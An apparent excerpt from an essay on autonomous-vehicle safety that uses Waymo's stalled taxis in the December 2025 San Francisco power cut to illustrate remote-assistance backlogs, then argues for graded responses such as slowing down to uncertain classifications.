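A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, but it can request help from a person elsewhere. Many cars did this at once during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Fortune (2025).

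Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused a surge in requests, which created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over, partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles.

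Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a support team can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives ten. If an outage raises demand to 120 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and a car that stops an hour later has to wait 12 minutes. Each request may be sensible on its own, but a citywide problem causes the whole fleet to send requests at the same time.

Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't judge from it how much the backlog contributed. A dark traffic light was also not an unknown unknown, because the cars had a rule for it. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queues, but it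 also relies more on the software's decisions.

### Graded responses

Designers can reply that the number of false alarms is unworkable only if every alarm triggers an emergency stop. Frueh reports the National Academies' suggestion that a car should slow down and take more pictures when its classification is uncertain. It can reserve hard braking for alarms that persist or concern an object in its path. The car need not slow down for every alarm. Zoppi and colleagues mention that a car can check GPS data when its classification of a road sign is uncertain.

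Suppose the car in the first example slows from 20 to 18 m/s at each alarm. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so it falls by 19%, and the camera captures more frames before the car reaches the object. With a false alarm every two seconds, the car would travel at 18 m/s almost all the time, and a 30-minute journey would take about 33 minutes. Passengers might accept that, but neither they nor the drivers behind them would accept an emergency stop every two seconds. A mild response is also much more likely to pass the test of preventing 530 times the harm it causes.

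The reply works best for machines that can slow down gradually. An aircraft on approach can't fly below its minimum speed to take more pictures, so it needs a different graded response, such as switching to another source of position data. The monitor also fails to flag five novel frames in the million, and these trigger no response. The car will probably be at its lower speed when they occur, but only because of unrelated false alarms, and it will not slow down any further.
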